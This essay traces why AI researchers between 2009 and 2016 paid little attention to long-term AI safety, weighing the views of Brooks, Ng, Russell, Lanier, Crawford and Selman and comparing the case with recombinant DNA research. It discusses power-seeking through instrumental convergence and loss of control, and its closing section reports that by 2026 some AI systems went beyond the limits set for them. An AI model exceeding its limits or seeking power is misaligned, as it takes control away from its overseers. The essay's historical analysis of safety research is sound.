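In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay on the website Robohub, Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, argued that malevolent AI was nothing to worry about for the next few hundred years. A Roomba finds its way around furniture and circles over dirty spots, but it does not know that people exist. Deep learning could pick out videos that contained cats without knowing that a cat is more like a dog than like a salamander. Brooks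 thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years.

Brooks also doubted that faster computers would close the gap. Engineers needed more than a century after the first aircraft to get one to land on a branch, as birds do all the time. They succeeded mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling, with some help from computing power.

This is a good argument against forecasts that depend on computing power alone, but it doesn't show when human-level AI will arrive. Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 forecasts of human-level AI, which found no difference between experts' predictions and other people's. He concluded that nobody knows and everyone is guessing. If so, experts also cannot know that human-level AI is centuries away.

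When people said advanced AI was centuries away, Russell usually answered with Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy, as he did again in a 2015 essay for Edge. The example shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong about what is possible. It shows less convincingly that danger can arrive without notice. Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in September 1933 and did his crucial experiment with uranium in March 1939. The first bomb exploded in 1945, nearly twelve years after his idea.

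Russell had a better reply to the point about malevolence. In the same essay he wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". On this view, a machine can do harm without ill will. Russell's reply does not refute Brooks's other point, because a machine would still have to understand people well to outwit them, whatever its motives.

Ng, a member of the AAAI panel, had become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He guessed that such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and said he did not know how to work productively on something so distant. As evidence, he said that translation programs had been trained on almost every Chinese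 text with an English version, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people did. He inferred that human-level AI would need very different methods.

Ng kept to this view after AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in the first game of their match. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng repeated the comparison in San Francisco hours later, on 9 March 2016.

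Russell agreed that few AI researchers thought superintelligence was imminent, but added that breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict. In a 2019 book he instead compared AI research to a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI researchers did. They still wanted work to start because the problem looked harder than managing climate change and might need several decades of preparation.

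The most-cited researchers' forecasts show why the preparation time matters. Their median answers gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. If the chance rises evenly between those dates and the safety research takes 20 years, researchers who started in 2013 would finish in 2033, with a 24 per cent chance that human-level AI had already arrived. If they started in 2030, they would finish in 2050, and the chance would be 50 per cent.

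That calculation assumes that work done in 2013 would be as useful as work done in 2030, which Ng doubted. His question about how anyone could work on the problem was harder to answer than his claim about the date. Sixteen months after the interview, Amodei and colleagues gave a practical answer in *Concrete Problems*.

Yann LeCun of Facebook argued in these years that people want to dominate one another because evolution gave them that drive, and that machines would lack it unless somebody built it in. This view was compatible with supporting research on making AI beneficial, and Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* lists him among the signatories of the 2015 open letter.

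The psychologist Steven Pinker made nearly the same argument in the Edge discussion. Muehlhauser answered him with instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine without a drive to dominate can still seek power as a means to almost any goal. This reply applies to LeCun too. However, it works only if the machine pursues its goal more or less without limit, and Burden and colleagues thought even human-level intelligence did not require such pursuit.

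### "The Myth of AI"

The Edge discussion began with *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier. He objected to the belief that AI techniques were leading to a new and superior form of life, and he considered that belief a religion with its own end of days. He did not object to the techniques themselves, some of which he had worked on.

Lanier asked his audience to imagine cheap, 3-D-printed drones that fly around killing people. In one version terrorists or bored teenagers send them out, and in the other an AI program does. He thought that because the deaths are the same either way, society should concentrate on controlling the drones, and that worrying about the program was a way to avoid that difficult political problem.

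Muehlhauser answered that this was like saying people rule the planet because of their hands rather than their intelligence. He also mentioned Knight Capital, a financial firm whose automated trading programs nearly bankrupted it faster than any person could react. Lanier's advice makes sense for drones, but it is less useful against a program that can find another method when people block the first, because a list of dangerous devices covers only the dangers somebody has thought of.

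The physicist Lee Smolin complained that people who worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Muehlhauser replied that neither MIRI nor Bostrom relied on Moore's law. He said most branches of AI had no good measure of progress, so his own estimates of when human-level AI would arrive covered a very wide range. This answers Smolin, but it also gives sceptics some support, because if nobody could measure progress, researchers had no clear signal that it was time to start working on safety.

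Lanier's economic argument was that translation programs depended on examples written by millions of human translators, and that companies collected these examples without paying for them. He thought that presenting the program as an intelligent being hid the people who did the work. This argument had little to do with superintelligence. He wanted critics of AI to pay attention to those translators, and to the careers that exaggerated promises had ruined in earlier AI winters.

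### Harms that already existed

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made a sharper argument about priorities in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times in June 2016. She called worry about superintelligence a distraction from the discrimination that existing systems might already be making worse. She wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. Her closing argument, which Boing Boing reproduced, was that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, while for people who already faced bias "the threats are here".

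Crawford was right that the harms she described had better evidence. But so few people worked on long-term safety that moving all of them to the study of bias would have made little difference, and donors who feared extinction might not have funded that work. Her argument is stronger for the press, because a newspaper that prints another story about killer robots has less space for one about software that judges use. Nobody seems to have measured whether coverage of one displaced coverage of the other.

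No one seems to have answered her directly, either. Russell's essay for Edge contains a partial answer, since he thought household robots and self-driving cars would need to learn human values long before superintelligence existed. A program that treats defendants unfairly may also have the wrong target, such as predicting arrests when the court wants to know about crimes. But sometimes the court should not use the program at all, and better research on goals does not help with that.

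The history of research on bias is also evidence about why researchers neglected long-term safety. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, trace it to people working on data mining in the mid-2000s. They gathered around a workshop on fairness and transparency, and didn't establish their own conference until 2017. So computer scientists were slow to organise even around harms they could measure. This suggests that their institutions discouraged work on harm in general, as Hecht and colleagues had complained.

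The evidence made some difference too. According to Andrus and colleagues, researchers on long-term safety still had no independent conference in 2021.

### What the two explanations predict

If attention was low because of institutions, it should have risen when the field gained respected supporters, money and places to publish, even without new technical results. If it was low because of the evidence, it should have risen after new technical results, and the researchers closest to those results should have changed their minds first.

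| Date | Technical results | Attention to long-term safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | | AAAI panel meets and is sceptical |
| Late 2012 | Toronto group wins the ImageNet challenge | |
| December 2013 | DeepMind reports a program that learns Atari games from the screen | |
| Summer 2014 | | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| January 2015 | | Puerto Rico conference, open letter, Musk's gift |
| February 2015 | DeepMind reports results on 49 Atari games | |
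| July 2015 | | 37 teams win grants |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | |
| June 2016 | | *Concrete Problems* |

AlphaGo cannot explain the rise in attention in 2015. The match took place more than a year after the conference, and the teams that spent Musk's money in 2016 had won their grants in the summer of 2015. The ImageNet result and the first Atari program came early enough to have caused it, but little happened for more than a year and a half after ImageNet. MIRI and FHI were still the only organisations in Farquhar's figures for 2014. Within a year of Bostrom's book, there was a conference, a letter with thousands of signatures and a grant programme.

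This order fits the institutional explanation somewhat better. But a slow response to the evidence would have produced much the same order, because researchers needed time to find out whether deep learning worked on anything besides photographs and speech.

The institutional explanation fits 2009 less well. The AAAI panel that year had most of what the organisers offered in 2015, except money. Its prominent members could discuss loss of control without embarrassment, so a respectable setting was not enough by itself to make them see the problem as urgent.

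The 300 applications for Musk's money suggest that many researchers would work on the subject if paid to, which supports the institutional explanation. But some applicants were relabelling work they already did, and all of them applied after deep learning had succeeded. A similar offer in 2009 would have been the best test, but nobody made one. Dietterich's view that grants would interest academics suggests that some would have applied, though probably far fewer than 300.

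A lack of evidence cannot by itself explain the low attention, because most of the leading deep learning researchers, who were closest to the new results, were not among the first to take long-term safety seriously. Ng and LeCun rejected the concern, and Bengio played it down on the radio. The early supporters included Russell, Selman and Horvitz, who had worked mainly on reasoning, search and decision-making. DeepMind's founders are an exception, but one of them, Shane Legg, was worried about AI well before the company had any results.

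### Selman's account

Selman, a chairman of the AAAI panel, offered a possible answer to this puzzle in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Puerto Rico conference. He recalled that the panel had felt AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". So he remembered the panel being influenced both by how far off the danger seemed and by who was warning about it.

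Five years later, Selman wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. His main reason was that machine perception had started to work after more than 50 years of effort. Researchers had designed methods for planning, search and reasoning that needed a description of the program's surroundings, and usually nothing could supply one. In 2005 Sebastian Thrun's team won a desert race with a driverless car called Stanley, but Selman described even that car as driving around "blind". Once programs could interpret images and sound, researchers could apply decades of older methods to the real world.

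For a specialist in planning, deep learning therefore removed the obstacle that had kept planning programs in the laboratory. A specialist in deep learning also knew how often such networks failed. This may be why Selman became concerned before Ng did, but that is a guess based on a few well-known people.

Selman also credited larger collections of human-labelled data, company engineering teams and commercial interest on a scale new to the field. His reasons did not include Bostrom, Musk or the press. A scientist addressing other scientists would naturally emphasise scientific results, and he presented no survey of his colleagues. Still, he is the best witness available, because he helped run the 2009 panel and spoke at the 2015 conference.

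Yampolskiy suggested a less flattering reason for scepticism. He thought people whose income and reputation depended on AI had an interest in not seeing the danger, like tobacco companies that insisted cigarettes were safe. If this were the main reason, researchers in companies should have been more sceptical than academics. Brooks, Ng and LeCun fit the pattern, but Horvitz was at Microsoft, and *Concrete Problems* had several authors at Google. In 2015 Amodei worked at Baidu, where Ng also worked, while advising Open Philanthropy on the risks of AI. The tobacco comparison is also flawed because cigarette companies, unlike AI researchers, had evidence that their product killed people.

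### Recombinant DNA and the Human Genome Project

Scientists in other fields have sometimes responded to a danger when they had only an argument that it existed. In 1974 Paul Berg and other American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Nobody was known to have fallen ill from such experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar and agreed that most of the experiments could resume, with stricter precautions for the more dangerous ones.

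Selman thought AI differed from the biologists' work in two ways. The biologists' experiments posed an immediate risk to the people doing them and to the public, which secure laboratories reduced by containing the organisms. AI researchers might agree to ban something specific, such as autonomous killer drones, but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, because face-recognition programs already existed and driverless cars also needed autonomous systems. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, including separate programs to monitor them while they ran.

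In 2009, nobody could have named a dangerous AI experiment to stop. Selman's contrast therefore supports the evidence explanation, although the lack of a specific danger and a practical remedy mattered more than the lack of a record of harm. Biologists also had an institutional advantage. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of their research, turned the Asilomar conclusions into rules for its grant holders in 1976. It relaxed the rules over the following years, as the experiments proved less dangerous than people had feared.

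The Human Genome Project shows that a funder can also reserve money for problems that have not yet appeared. James Watson, who led the project at the National Institutes of Health, announced in 1988 that part of its budget would go to ethical and social questions. The share was about 3 per cent at first and later 5 per cent. Researchers used the money to study subjects such as genetic privacy and discrimination by insurers, years before anyone had finished sequencing a human genome.

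Three per cent of the US government's unclassified AI spending in 2015 would have been $33 million, ten times Farquhar's total for long-term safety. Most of it would probably have gone to near-term issues, as happened in genetics, but even a tenth of it would have doubled the money for long-term work.

The main difference was institutional. Watson ran a single project and had the authority to set aside part of its budget. Several agencies funded American AI research through thousands of grants, and nobody could reserve 3 per cent of the total.

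### Did the safety community keep others out?

Other critics have looked for an explanation in the habits of the people who did work on long-term safety. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe them as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future.

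Ahmed and colleagues studied four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence*, chooses a career to reduce the risks of AI, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evening.

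This helps explain how the community grew, especially after 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried briefly became a large donor. It explains less about the years before 2016. Ahmed and colleagues trace the community's beginnings to the early 2000s, but it was then too small to exclude many people.

The field's insularity could still have put people off. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk formed their own intellectual community, which avoided academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths. MIRI, an early example, published most of its work outside academic journals.

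In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons and turn people who doubt the existential risk against safety measures in general. To show how much other safety work exists, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers. They began with almost 2,800 papers and kept 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example when a program misclassifies a slightly corrupted image. The number of papers per year had grown since 2016.

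Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review shows that many people do safety research without discussing extinction. They counted papers and did not ask researchers why they had avoided the subject, so the review doesn't show that talk of extinction drove anyone away. They excluded most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the work on existential risk appears. They also kept only papers that gave the need for safe AI as a motive, so part of the growth in the number of papers may reflect a greater willingness to state that motive.

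The open letter of January 2015 is better evidence for their argument, because leading researchers signed it after showing little interest in MIRI's version of the problem. Its broad wording probably helped, though the famous supporters and Musk's money, which came in the same few weeks, may have helped too.

Researchers still disagree about what "AI safety" should cover. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition that includes any research project meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and argues that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field. By that definition, far more than ten people were working on AI safety in 2015.

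### Judging 2009 from 2026

By 2026 AI systems could write software and carry out long tasks with little help, and developers had reported that some went beyond the limits set for them. These events are better evidence about some of the 2009 sceptics' claims than about others.

Later progress in AI counts heavily against confident claims that advanced AI was centuries away. Brooks's example of the cat and the salamander is out of date, because a chatbot can now explain the difference at length. Selman was also too cautious about common sense, which he listed as an important unknown in 2015. His example was the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam," which a person immediately understands to mean that the table was made of Styrofoam. Only about four years later, language models were correctly answering more than 90 per cent of the questions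 in a standard test of this kind.

In 2019, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said in Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference* that statements about what AI cannot do were trivial if they referred to the present, and "undefended" if they referred to the next 30 years or so. Warnings have the same problem, since nobody in 2009 could have checked a claim that AI would be dangerous by 2040.

A forecast can turn out badly even if the reasoning behind it was good. Suppose that in 2009 one researcher gave a 2 per cent chance that AI systems like those of 2026 would exist by that year, and another gave 20 per cent. Their arrival is a good reason to trust the second researcher more in future. But she may have been guessing, while the first may have reasoned carefully from fifty years of disappointing results.

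People also tend to remember the warnings that later seemed justified. In a 2000 article in *Wired*, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened humanity, but the self-replicating nanomachines he feared have not appeared. A scientist who took every such warning seriously would have spent much of her time on dangers that did not materialise, and in 2009 she could not have known which one would look most urgent in 2026.

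Recent events also don't show that more work in 2009 would have helped. Almost nobody then expected the most capable systems to be neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and companies make little use of MIRI's decision theory when they train these networks. Earlier concern about AI may have brought the danger closer, because it was one of the reasons Musk and Altman gave for founding OpenAI. But some people who took up the subject early, such as Amodei and Christiano, later developed methods that companies used.

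The central claim, that people could permanently lose control of AI, remains untested. Rapid progress has made the machines Bostrom described more plausible, but it has not shown whether they would behave as he expected.

Even without hindsight, the field did too little by the standard the AAAI panel set in 2009. The panel had recommended more research on what complex systems might do, and five years later Horvitz still thought much of the work on safe behaviour remained to be done.
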